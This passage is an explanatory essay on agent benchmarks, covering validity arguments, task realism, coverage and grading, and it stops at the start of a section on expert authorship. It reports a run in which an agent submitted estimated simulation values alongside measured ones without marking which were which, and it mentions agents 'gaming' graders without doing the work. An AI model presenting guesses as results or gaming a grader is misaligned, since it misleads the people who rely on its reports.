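# What makes a benchmark of AI agents trustworthy: realistic professional tasks, expert authorship and expert review

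## What an agent benchmark is and what its score is meant to show

A benchmark of AI agents is a fixed collection of tasks and a method of marking the results, which researchers use to measure how much work an AI system can complete without help. In newer benchmarks, the tasks come from paid occupations such as accounting, law, engineering and software development. An agent attempts each task, a program or a person marks the result, and the benchmark's makers publish a summary figure, usually the share of tasks completed. AI companies quote these figures when they release a model, and employers and governments use them to judge what AI can do at work. The figures are a sound basis for those judgments only if the tasks resemble the work and the marking separates good results from bad ones, and a reader cannot tell either from the figure alone.

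### The parts of a benchmark

An *agent* is an AI model together with the software, called a *harness*, that lets it act in several steps using tools, files and programs. The harness works in a loop. Each time, it sends the model the instructions and a record of everything so far, carries out the step the model chooses next (such as a typed command, a mouse click or an edit to a file), and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model submits its work or the time runs out. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used harnesses.

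A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, in several harnesses on the same tasks. The model scored 38.9 out of 100 in one harness and 33.1 in another.

A *task* is one piece of work for the agent: instructions, input files and an environment to work in. Tasks vary widely in size. In a short example from *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), the agent must reply with a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, taking the share price from a valuation model and the earnings per share from the annual accounts. It has to find both sources among the files of a simulated banking project, and such projects hold 166 files on average. The freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) are much larger and took the people who first did them 28.9 hours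 on average.

The *deliverable* is the file, message or changed system state the agent must produce. For the price-to-earnings task, it is a message containing one number. Many benchmarks also include a *reference output*, an expert's finished version of the deliverable, kept for comparison. Each project in the Remote Labor Index has a written brief, a folder of input files and the deliverable a professional made from them.

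Marking often follows a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are usually yes-or-no questions. The experts who wrote the rubrics for APEX-Agents included only what a complete answer must contain, which came to about four criteria per task, while JobBench averages 35.6. The *grader*, which decides the score, can be a program, a human expert or an AI model, called a *model judge*. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for workplace tasks, lists examples of all three: a language model for APEX-Agents, expert assessment for the Remote Labor Index and rules for a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam.

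This machinery separates agent benchmarks from older question-and-answer benchmarks. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the model picks an option and a program compares it with the key. The test has no environment that could fail, and each question has only one right answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, identify two added difficulties in agent benchmarks. First, the makers have to build an environment with working tools, and a fault there can make a task impossible or let the agent take a shortcut. Second, the deliverables have no fixed form. Two correct repairs to the same program may share no line of code, so the grader needs a way to recognise correct solutions that its author did not foresee.

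### One task from start to score

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam (ALE) with more than 250 industry experts in a project led by the University of California, Berkeley. One of its tasks comes from plastics manufacturing, in which a factory makes parts by forcing molten plastic into a steel mould. Before the factory commits to the tooling, an engineer simulates the process to predict the pressures and forces the mould must bear and how long each cycle will take. The task uses Moldex3D, a commercial program for such simulations.

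The agent works on a remote virtual machine with four folders. The *input* folder holds files that the agent may read but not change. The *software* folder holds the installed programs. The agent may save its deliverables only in the *output* folder. The *reference* folder holds the correct results, which the agent cannot access during the run and only the scoring code reads.

For the mould task, the input consists of three things:

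- a prepared Moldex3D project, with the material and the geometry of a mould that makes four parts at once;
- a specification of the process settings to apply;
- a blank template that names every value the agent must report.

The agent has to open the project, enter the settings and run four analyses, which cover mould filling, the packing of extra plastic under pressure, cooling, and warping of the finished part. It then has to copy the results into a file in the output folder. The template requires the injection pressure, the pressure when the machine switches from filling to packing, the clamping force, the cooling and cycle times, and the part's volume and weight.

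The scoring program first rejects a submission if its results file is missing, malformed or empty of values. Otherwise, it compares each reported number with the reference value produced by the simulation software and gives credit if the number is within 1 percent of that value. If the reference clamping force were 200 tonnes, any answer from 198 to 202 would pass. An agent whose numbers are poor can still earn a little credit for the project files it generated.

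Sun and colleagues describe a run in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, using the Claude Code harness, worked through the set-up in Moldex3D and submitted a results file. It scored 0.4762 out of 1 because it had estimated some of the values instead of reading them from a completed simulation.

ALE reports a mean score and a full-pass rate, which counts only tasks that earn full credit. This run contributes 0.476 to the mean score but counts as a failure in the full-pass rate. For this task, the full-pass rate is closer to how an engineer would see the result, because a results sheet that mixes measured and invented numbers without marking which are which is arguably worse than a half-empty one.

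The run also shows a limit of the grader. It checks only the numbers, not how the agent got them, so an estimate that landed within 1 percent would earn the same credit as a measurement. The tight tolerance makes that unlikely for a quantity like clamping force. It is probably more likely for volume and weight, which depend largely on the part's shape and material. Still, this task is close to the best case for automatic marking, because the correct answers are numbers and another run of the simulation can confirm them. Legal memos and animated films have no such answer key, and ALE uses other methods to grade them.

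### Seven benchmarks

Seven benchmarks recur in the argument over agents and professional work, and they differ in how their makers chose the work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 high-earning, mostly digital occupations within them. Li and colleagues started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers said which of their duties they would like to hand to an AI system. APEX-Agents covers only three professions.

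Two of the seven cover only software. SWE-bench Verified is a screened subset of an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, whose tasks are real problem reports ("issues") from public software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers helped screen the tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to require longer and harder changes, some of them to code that has never been public.

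Several benchmark makers publish only some of their tasks. They keep the rest back as a *private set* so that nobody can train a model on it.

| Benchmark | Maker | Date | Number of tasks | Where the tasks came from | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI | 2025 | 1,320 (220 public) | Professionals, from their own work | Experts comparing unlabelled deliverables |
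| Agents' Last Exam (ALE) | Sun and colleagues, led from UC Berkeley | June 2026 | 1,490 (150 public) | Experts' completed projects, plus commissioned tasks | Mostly programs; a model judge for a small share |
| APEX-Agents | Vidgen and colleagues, Mercor | January 2026 | 480 (all public) | Bankers, consultants and lawyers, inside simulated client projects | Model judge with a rubric |
| Remote Labor Index | Mazeika and colleagues, Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | October 2025 | 240 (10 public) | Mostly freelancers' past work | Human evaluators |
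| JobBench | Li and colleagues, led from the University of Washington | May 2026 | 130 | Duties that workers want to delegate, drafted by annotators and expanded with AI help | Model judge with chained yes-or-no criteria |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, with the authors of SWE-bench | August 2024 | 500 | Resolved issues in 12 public Python projects | Hidden software tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | Deng and colleagues, Scale AI | September 2025 | 1,865 (731 public) | Code changes in 41 projects, 18 of them belonging to start-ups | Software tests that people have reviewed |

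The task counts of ALE and GDPval are not quite comparable. ALE's 1,490 tasks come from 960 distinct workflows, because one workflow can supply several tasks with different inputs. For example, a single machining job appears with 18 different workpieces. At publication, 323 of the 1,490 tasks had not yet passed the makers' final quality check. Patwardhan and colleagues base their reported GDPval results on the 220 public tasks.

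### From a score to a claim

A score of 40 percent means something different in each of these benchmarks. In APEX-Agents, the headline score is the chance that an agent meets every rubric criterion in one attempt at a randomly chosen task, so an agent that met three out of four criteria on every task would score zero. In the Remote Labor Index, it is the share of projects on which human evaluators find the agent's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. In GDPval, graders rank deliverables without knowing which came from a person, and the score is how often the model's deliverable wins or ties.

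Each of these describes what happened on a particular set of tasks, but readers usually want to know whether an agent can be trusted with a kind of work. Educational testers face the same problem when they judge a pupil from an exam result, and they have a developed theory of how to make that inference.

Its central term is *validity*, meaning how well a score supports a claim. Calling a benchmark "valid" is therefore shorthand, because the same score can support one claim well and another badly. A full mark on the mould task would be good evidence that an agent can operate Moldex3D from a written specification, but weak evidence that it can do a tooling engineer's job, which includes deciding what the specification should be. The psychologist Samuel Messick set out the standard version of this view in 1989, treating validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used. His position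 came to dominate the field, though some theorists still hold that validity belongs to the test itself.

Kane (2013), in *The Argument-Based Approach to Validation*, turned the view into a procedure. Anyone who proposes to use a score first writes out the inferences that lead from the observed performance to the conclusion or decision, along with the assumptions behind each inference. Others can then check whether the argument is complete and coherent and whether its assumptions are plausible. In Kane's sense, a claim is not valid if it is not clearly stated or rests on a doubtful assumption. Lauwaert, in *On Validity*, credits the approach with bringing the older kinds of validity, including Messick's emphasis, into one logical structure. The approach also has a practical use for sceptical readers of a benchmark, since it requires them to identify the step they dispute.

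For agent benchmarks the chain starts from "this agent scored X" and ends at "this agent can be relied on for this work". It needs five premises:

1. The tasks represent the work.
2. Each task is a fair test: an agent can complete it if, and only if, the agent has the ability that the task is for. This is *task validity*.
3. The grader passes good work and only good work. This is *outcome validity*.
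4. The agent earned the reported score, and other people can reproduce it.
5. Success on the tasks carries over to the workplace.

X must also be high enough for the purpose, which depends on what a failure would cost.

**The tasks represent the work.** A benchmark can fail to represent an occupation by leaving out parts of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval excludes work that requires communication between people. They also note that its instructions supply the full context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the job is before they can start it. A high score on such tasks supports a claim about well-specified desk work, but not about the rest of the occupation.

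Zhu and colleagues introduced the terms "task validity" and "outcome validity" in a checklist for agent benchmarks. An example from OpenAI's review of the original SWE-bench shows how closely the two can be linked. The agent saw the code and an issue report saying that a function in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it. The hidden test accepted a fix only if the fix produced a warning that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words the library's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see.

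One can call this an unfair task, since programming skill would not reveal the required sentence, or a bad grader, since the test would reject sensible repairs. The makers could fix it by adding the wording to the instructions or by loosening the test.

Such faults can lower a score, as impossible tasks and over-strict tests do, or raise it, as shortcuts and lax tests do. Employers have most to fear from a score that is too high. OpenAI worried about SWE-bench scores being too low, because it used the benchmark to watch for dangerous levels of autonomy in its own models and could miss them if the benchmark understated a model's ability.

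An agent may pass a task without earning it, either because the task or its answer was in the model's training data (*contamination*) or because the agent found a way to satisfy the grader without doing the work (*gaming*). Luck also affects the score. Agents do not behave identically from run to run, so a lead of a point or two may disappear when the benchmark is run again.

**Success on the benchmark carries over to real work.** An agent that completes realistic tasks on a test machine may still fail in an office, where conditions differ and nobody has a reference folder. This premise is the hardest to check with a benchmark alone.

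Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to testing theory's use of the word validity for two incompatible things, both support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. The objection applies to agent benchmarks. Even if a benchmark showed beyond doubt that an agent drafts sound contracts, a law firm might still have good reason not to use it, such as confidentiality or liability. The five premises therefore support only a factual conclusion about the agent, and no benchmark score alone can settle whether to employ it.

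### How much evidence benchmarks usually offer

AI researchers have begun to apply the same theory. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define *construct validity* as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16 percent included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

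These figures cover the field up to 2024, before six of the seven benchmarks above appeared, and include many question-and-answer tests, so they should not be used to judge GDPval or ALE. They do explain why the newer benchmarks emphasize real tasks so strongly.

Real tasks solve only part of the problem, however, because validity has several kinds, which Bean and colleagues take from psychology. *Face validity* means that a test appears to measure the right thing. A task set in Moldex3D has it because the screen looks like an engineer's screen, but a benchmark can have strong face validity and still lack the other kinds. *Content validity* means that the tasks cover all the important aspects of what is being measured (premise 1). *Ecological validity* means that the test is relevant to real settings, and *predictive validity* means that it can forecast later performance (both premise 5).

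Statistics can supply some of the missing evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions. Tests of the same ability should give results that rise and fall together (*convergent validity*), and that shared pattern should be distinct from the results of tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). If two benchmarks of legal work ranked the same agents in opposite orders, at least one would be measuring something other than legal work. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two benchmarks could agree even though both leave out clients who change their minds.

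### When four premises hold and the fifth fails

An invented case shows why the argument needs its last premise. Suppose an association of accountants builds a benchmark of monthly bookkeeping from 300 tasks, drawn at random from the past work of several hundred bookkeepers. Each task covers one client for one month. The agent receives the opening balances, bank statements and invoices, and must produce the closing balances. A second bookkeeper completes every task from the same files, so the tasks are fair. The grader and a panel of accountants reach the same verdict in every case. The agent scores 95 percent, and an outside laboratory gets the same score with unpublished tasks. Premises 1 to 4 all hold in this case.

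A firm now gives the agent its clients' books for a year. The benchmark started every month from opening balances that a human bookkeeper had got right, but at the firm the agent's closing balances for January become its opening balances for February, so an uncorrected mistake in January makes every later month wrong too. If new mistakes occur independently in 5 percent of months and nobody corrects them, the chance that a client's books are still right at the end of December is 0.95 to the power of 12, or about 54 percent. Across the year, about 73 percent of the monthly accounts are right, compared with the 95 percent the firm had expected.

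Premise 1 arguably held, because the tasks were a faithful sample of what bookkeepers do in a month. One could object that real bookkeeping comes in sequences and the tasks did not, and the border between the two premises is partly a matter of convention. But the agent took over every month, including those whose results it would later depend on, and no sample of past human work contains that situation. The firm could have found the problem by letting the agent keep a few clients' books for half a year alongside a bookkeeper. Using 3,000 tasks of the same kind instead of 300 would only have measured more precisely how often the agent gets a single month right.

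## Realism: whether the tasks represent professional work

Almost every maker of an agent benchmark calls its tasks realistic. The word can refer to three different properties:

- *Coverage* concerns the sample: which occupations the tasks come from, and which activities within each occupation.
- *Authenticity* concerns origin: whether somebody did the task as real work before it became a test.
- *Fidelity* concerns working conditions: whether the agent has to cope with the untidy files, missing context and professional software that a person in the job would face, and whether it has colleagues to ask.

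A benchmark can have authenticity, coverage or fidelity and lack the other two. SWE-bench Verified is authentic because every task began as a reported problem in real software, but it covers only 12 Python projects. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 65 professional fields, from customs processing to nuclear safety, but language models generated its tasks. APEX-Agents has considerable fidelity because the agent must search the files of a whole banking project, but the project is simulated.

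Poor coverage narrows the range of work to which a score applies. An invented task may omit a complication that its author never thought of, or demand something nobody in the job would want. Poor fidelity usually makes the score too high, because the makers have removed obstacles that the agent will meet at work.

### Which jobs and activities the tasks cover

Benchmark makers need a list of work to sample from, and many start with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the US government's scheme for sorting jobs. Its 2018 edition has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups. The Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network (O\*NET) describes what people in each occupation do. For example, it lists preparing adjusting journal entries as a task for accountants. O\*NET also rates the relevance, importance and frequency of each task, and it records broader "work activities",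 such as getting information, that occur in many jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wage data by SOC code, so researchers can estimate how many people do a kind of work and what they earn.

Patwardhan and colleagues used these records to choose the occupations in GDPval:

1. They kept the sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, which left nine.
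2. They assigned every occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it.
3. They estimated each occupation's total wages by multiplying the number of workers by their average pay.
4. They had a language model, GPT-4o, label each O\*NET task of an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of its work, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency.
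5. They took the five qualifying occupations with the highest total wages in each sector.

If an occupation had three tasks weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the 0.3 task was physical, its digital share would be 0.7 and the occupation would qualify.

GDPval, the benchmark described in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, with five in each sector except retail trade, which has four. People in these occupations earn a combined $3 trillion or so a year. Some of the occupations, such as registered nurses and recreation workers, are surprising for a benchmark of desk work. GDPval leaves out the physical part of a nurse's job, so a good result on its nursing tasks is evidence about care plans and similar documents but little evidence about nursing as a whole.

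Despite its name, the benchmark uses economic weight only to choose occupations. Each occupation has 30 tasks, five of them public, so recreation workers count as much as software developers in an average over tasks. A 50 percent win rate therefore does not mean that AI could do half of the work in these occupations, measured by wages.

Coverage also matters within an occupation. The 220 public GDPval tasks involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities but only 208 (about 14 percent) of the 1,470 specific tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. Professionals rated the public tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well each represented their occupation. These ratings are decent evidence that the individual tasks are typical but weaker evidence that they together cover the job, since five typical legal memos would all earn high ratings and still leave out negotiation.

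Sun and colleagues chose to screen occupations for Agents' Last Exam (ALE) rather than rank industries by economic size. They had a small language model search all 1,016 O\*NET entries for work whose main products are made on a computer, require expertise and can be evaluated objectively. After they merged related entries, 117 SOC occupations remained. They grouped these into 51 subfields by field, method and type of product, and experts checked the borderline cases. Sun and colleagues then added four subfields for digital work too new to appear in the 2018 classification, for a total of 55.

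ALE has at least one task in each of its 55 subfields. When Sun and colleagues sorted other benchmarks into the same subfields, GDPval covered 16, the Remote Labor Index 14 and SWE-bench 5. ALE's full coverage is less impressive than it looks, because its makers defined the subfields and then collected tasks to fill them. Subfields with only one or two tasks are also barely sampled.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), who are outside the seven benchmarks' teams, conducted the broadest survey of coverage in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They examined 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total, and had GPT-5 match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O\*NET's occupations and activities. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with GPT-5 about 90 percent of the time.

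The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics. The researchers added up Bureau of Labor Statistics counts by occupation and found that this job family accounts for 7.6 percent of all US employment, including physical jobs. Some workers may have been counted twice because several O\*NET entries can share a SOC code, so the exact percentage is less certain than the imbalance between tasks and employment.

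Benchmarks give little attention to other fields that are also mostly digital. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88 percent of management work is digital, yet management accounted for only 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples. Legal work, which they estimate is 70 percent digital, accounted for 0.3 percent. Benchmarks also concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

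This emphasis on programming is partly defensible because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, software is useful in nearly every field and an agent that programs well could speed up other work. That may justify building such agents, but a programming score gives little information about how an agent would handle an ambiguous contract. The survey includes GDPval and a few public projects from the Remote Labor Index but not ALE, JobBench or APEX-Agents, so its findings don't necessarily apply to the newest benchmarks.

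Any single coverage percentage needs careful interpretation because it depends on how finely the classification divides work. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations its makers considered (about 5 percent), 16 of ALE's 55 subfields (29 percent), and 47.8 percent of the much broader job domains that Wang and colleagues used.

### What the sample should stand for

Even with a perfect list of occupations, a benchmark maker must decide how much each kind of work should count. This choice can change the overall score considerably, because agents are far better at some fields than at others. On ALE, two leading models averaged roughly 55 to 85 percent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25 percent in education.

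GDPval favours occupations with large total wages, which suits a reader who wants to know how much paid work AI might affect. Li and colleagues object that choosing tasks by economic value frames AI as a replacement for people. Their alternative, JobBench, starts from workers' own wishes.

The benchmark draws on WorkBank, a survey in which workers rated their O\*NET duties from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to take them over. Li and colleagues ranked occupations that averaged above 3 by total wages, so the selection still reflects economic weight. From the 35 occupations they chose, they kept duties that also scored above 3, that an agent could do digitally, and that a grader could evaluate.

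JobBench compares one of its tasks for news reporters with one from GDPval. Reporters most wanted to delegate checking reference materials for facts. In the GDPval task, the agent edits a story using an already assembled packet of sources. In the JobBench task, the agent compares water-quality data, federal guidance and disease surveillance from several years, finds where pollution exceeded the legal thresholds, and prepares an editorial package.

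JobBench is the more useful guide for a reporter who wants help with fact-checking, but it represents reporting as a whole poorly because it leaves out the tasks reporters prefer to do themselves. The selection rule also doesn't settle whether agents will assist people or replace them. A newspaper with a reliable fact-checking agent could give its reporters more time for interviews, or it could employ fewer reporters.

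Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, predict that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors that can use the most capable models profitably. *GDPx* therefore covers 11 such domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law, rather than choosing them by GDP share or from the occupational lists. It deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 percent on the benchmark.

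This is a reasonable way to choose tasks for comparing frontier models on expensive technical work. But the choice depends on a forecast, which the benchmark cannot test because it has no tasks from the sectors left out on the basis of that forecast. Kan and colleagues also wanted tasks that current models would rarely solve, and nearly every model scores zero in finance and law. Because the tasks were chosen partly for their difficulty, a score of 12 percent does not show how much of a chip designer's ordinary work an agent could handle.

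### Whether the task was ever real work

The Remote Labor Index has the strongest claim to authenticity. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought 550 projects they had already completed, for an average of $41 each. The researchers then filtered and cleaned these projects. Of the final 240, 207 came from job posts on Upwork, and most of the rest came from digital work that the researchers found online and used with the creators' permission. One project calls for a 3D model and photorealistic images of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone.

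The median project in Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark took its human author 11.5 hours and cost $200. They used Upwork's job categories because they found O\*NET better suited to long-term occupations than to freelance work. They report that the completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs, a useful check that few benchmark makers can offer.

Because a professional produced each deliverable, the natural standard for the agent's version is whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The latest figures in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* are 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the update to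 July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

The rise partly reflects better harnesses. In the newer runs, each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its drafts. Still, a sixfold increase in nine months on work that people had sold is strong evidence of progress.

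The same results show why task length is not a substitute for coverage. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours and worse as tasks grew longer. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. They finished in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but failed at music transcription that a skilled person can do quickly. Two benchmarks with equally long tasks could therefore give very different scores if one included more music transcription and less programming.

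Buying finished work has its own biases. Freelancers could sell only what they had permission to share, which rules out much confidential work, and they may have offered projects that went well. They also supplied the brief and input files after the job was over, so the brief may no longer show any confusion that they and the client had sorted out along the way.

Benchmarks that draw on experts' past work vary in how closely their tasks follow it. OpenAI describes GDPval tasks as coming from an actual piece of work or "a similarly constructed piece of work product", a looser standard than a project somebody sold. Sun and colleagues describe ALE's tasks as projects that experts had already completed, but they also classify 530 of the 1,490 as commissioned. A commissioned task can be good, especially if its author does such work every week, but it lacks the evidence that a client or employer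 once wanted exactly that result.

JobBench, whose annotators drafted the tasks with AI help, is further removed from real work. In the harder half of the benchmark, 51.7 percent of the reference files are real public records and the rest are synthetic. The easier half uses only real files, so more authentic material did not make the tasks harder.

No agent could reasonably complete some of the tasks that benchmark makers have taken from real software repositories, so a task can come from real work and still be unfair.

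OccuBench sacrifices almost all authenticity to cover more kinds of work. Hu and colleagues wanted to test agents on work such as emergency triage, customs processing and nuclear reactor monitoring. Most of this work has no public test environment, and a mistake in a real environment could be irreversible. They therefore had a language model simulate the environment. The model receives a set of rules, a list of the agent's tools and a starting situation, such as a queue of patients. Each time the agent uses a tool, the model invents a plausible response, using the conversation record to keep the situation consistent.

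Language models also generated the tasks, the solution plans and the marking criteria. Hu and colleagues ran each task several times and discarded those that agents always or never solved, which left 382 tasks in 100 scenarios. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 79.6 percent.

The simulator may be wrong about the job. A model that misunderstands triage can reward an agent that shares the misunderstanding, and no one involved has worked in an emergency department. The quality of the simulator matters, and GPT-5.2, the best agent, was the worst simulator of those tested. With a sufficiently capable simulator, Hu and colleagues found that comparisons between pairs of agents came out the same way 85.7 percent of the time, which shows some stability across simulators. Only a comparison with a real hospital or control room could show that the simulators are accurate, so the scores are better suited to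 finding weaknesses in agents than to clearing them for such work.

Simulation does make controlled experiments easy. Hu and colleagues introduced faults into the environment and watched what happened to the average score:

| Condition | Average completion rate |
|---|---|
| No faults | 67.5% |
| Visible errors, such as a timeout | 62.6% |
| Silent faults, such as missing fields or cut-off lists | 53.4% |

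Agents can retry after an error message, but they often fail to notice that an answer is incomplete. Professionals often work with incomplete data, but a benchmark built from finished projects with clean inputs would not reveal this weakness.

### Files, context, software and colleagues

A benchmark's realism depends heavily on what its makers leave out. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude from GDPval any task that requires proprietary software, access to personal information, communication between people, or extensive tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people pick up on the job and rarely write down. These exclusions make the tasks easier to distribute and grade, but they also remove much of what distinguishes an experienced employee from a capable outsider.

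To see how much the detailed instructions helped, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts of an early version of the public tasks to an average of 42 percent of their original length. The new prompts no longer explained where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem or exactly how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's deliverables and found them worse than those it produced from the full prompts. In particular, the model struggled to work out the missing context.

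The drop in GDPval scores when prompts are shortened is direct evidence that full instructions raise scores, but its cause is hard to determine. An agent may lose to a human deliverable only because it does not know the preferred format. A competent new employee could make the same mistake, but would normally ask. Testing professionals on the shortened prompts, with and without the chance to ask questions, would show how much of the loss comes from poor judgment and how much from missing information.

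Detailed and vague prompts can both be realistic, at different stages of a job. Expert graders rated 89 percent of the public GDPval tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. This seems to suggest that the original prompts are realistic and the shortened ones are artificially vague. But GDPval tasks start after someone has decided what to produce. As OpenAI points out, before a junior lawyer receives a clear request for a legal brief, some lawyer has to talk to the client and decide that a brief is the right response.

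A task's realism also depends on its files. About a third of GDPval tasks come with no reference files, and the public tasks average about two. Li and colleagues criticise the GDPval packets as relatively clean. JobBench tasks average 3.9 files, not many more, but the files may contradict one another and the agent has to decide which to trust. The number of files is therefore at best a rough guide to how hard they are to work with, since one outdated price list in a folder of four can be more of an obstacle than a hundred irrelevant documents.

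The software is the most realistic part of ALE. Agents have access to the programs professionals use, and 34 percent of the public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool. Yet agents seldom used graphical programs and often wrote scripts instead. Sun and colleagues suggest that they did so because they lacked specialised knowledge. A client may not care how a correct file was made, but in the mould task an agent that avoids Moldex3D can only guess.

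Interaction with other people is the part of professional work that benchmarks most often omit. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require it, and in GDPval the agent submits its work once and cannot revise it after feedback. The effect on scores is uncertain, because asking questions would help an agent that knows what it is missing, but a client who changes the brief halfway through would make the job harder.

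An organisation can test agents under conditions much closer to its own by using its own work as the tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this at the research group Epoch AI with tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools as employees do, and staff judged them by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65 percent of the marking criteria, which is not the same as completing 65 percent of the tasks. The tasks are real and the test conditions closely match the job, but they cover only one employer. The results are therefore exactly what Epoch needs but of limited use to a different kind of organisation, such as a hospital.

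### Realistic work and checkable work

Realism often conflicts with reliable marking, and ALE's admission rules require both. A task must be representative, using the software that experts in the field would choose. It must also be complex enough to take an expert substantial time, and verifiable, so that a program can check the result or a grader can apply an unambiguous rubric to it.

The complexity rule does little to make the tasks less realistic. Sun and colleagues would reject the task "apply a color filter in DaVinci" (a video-editing program) because it is a single edit. They prefer a task in which the agent moves a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out of each frame, combining the two videos and matching their colours. The larger task is closer to what a client would pay for.

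The verifiability rule reduces realism more. Sun and colleagues reject "design an RPG game with monsters" because the request provides no objective target. They accept reproducing an existing role-playing game in the program RPG Maker XP instead. A grader can then run the same sequence of player actions in both versions and compare the maps, the characters' attributes and the events.

Reproducing a game tests real skills, because the agent must work out the original's rules and rebuild them in professional software. Comparing the reproduction with the original is also much more reliable than asking a model whether a new game seems good. But the agent no longer has to decide what the game should be, so the task leaves out the design part of a game designer's job.

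Critics argue that repeatedly choosing tasks because they are easy to grade biases a benchmark's whole sample. Wang and colleagues say benchmarks concentrate on programming because their makers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and success is easy to verify. Hong and colleagues list the preference for easily graded tasks among the reasons benchmark scores outpace AI's economic effects.

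The possible bias depends on how much of the work is checkable. Suppose a fraction *c* of an occupation's work is checkable, and an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of that part. With no information about the rest, its success rate on the whole job could be anywhere from *cp* to *cp* + (1 − *c*). If 60 percent of the work is checkable and the agent succeeds on 70 percent of that part, the range is 42 to 82 percent. Adding checkable tasks to the benchmark would make the 70 percent estimate more precise but would not narrow this range.

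The truth probably lies towards the lower end. AI developers can train models on tasks that a program can mark, and Sun and colleagues observe that progress tends to accelerate once a field has a widely used, verifiable test. Agents should therefore improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks favour. This is only a tendency, though, and checkable work can still be very hard. In the results Sun and colleagues published, the best agent earned full credit on only 24 percent of ALE's public tasks.

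Filtering tasks by agents' results can add to the bias. Li and colleagues kept a JobBench task only if agents had collectively satisfied more than 90 percent of its rubrics over repeated runs. This removes many impossible tasks and faulty criteria, but it also removes sound tasks that are beyond today's agents. The runs alone are not enough to distinguish these sound tasks from the flawed ones, so the benchmark is most likely to lose the work that agents do worst.

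Defenders of checkable tasks reasonably reply that a score nobody can reproduce is useless, however realistic the work. A narrow claim with strong evidence may be more useful than a broad claim that depends on graders' tastes. The missing design work doesn't matter to a buyer who only needs an agent to run simulations from a written specification. The reply fails only when somebody uses the narrow score to support the broad claim.

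Human graders allow a benchmark to include more open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index includes animation and architecture projects. Its makers found detailed rubrics inadequate for these projects because a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. But human grading is slow. In GDPval, an expert took more than an hour on average to grade each comparison.

Some work cannot be included in a benchmark even when humans do the grading. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories and removed 21, including those where the work requires physical labour, takes time to show results, or cannot easily be inspected in a web browser. The final projects cover 23 of the remaining 43. Because the researchers publish these exclusions, readers can see that the 15.8 percent automation rate does not apply to local photography, search-engine optimisation or the server side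 of a website.

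## Expert authorship: who writes the tasks and what they must supply

A task's author decides what the agent must do, which files it receives and what counts as good work. Most makers of professional benchmarks recruit practitioners to write tasks that people in the job would recognise, and they cite the practitioners' credentials as a reason to trust the scores.

### What counts as an expert

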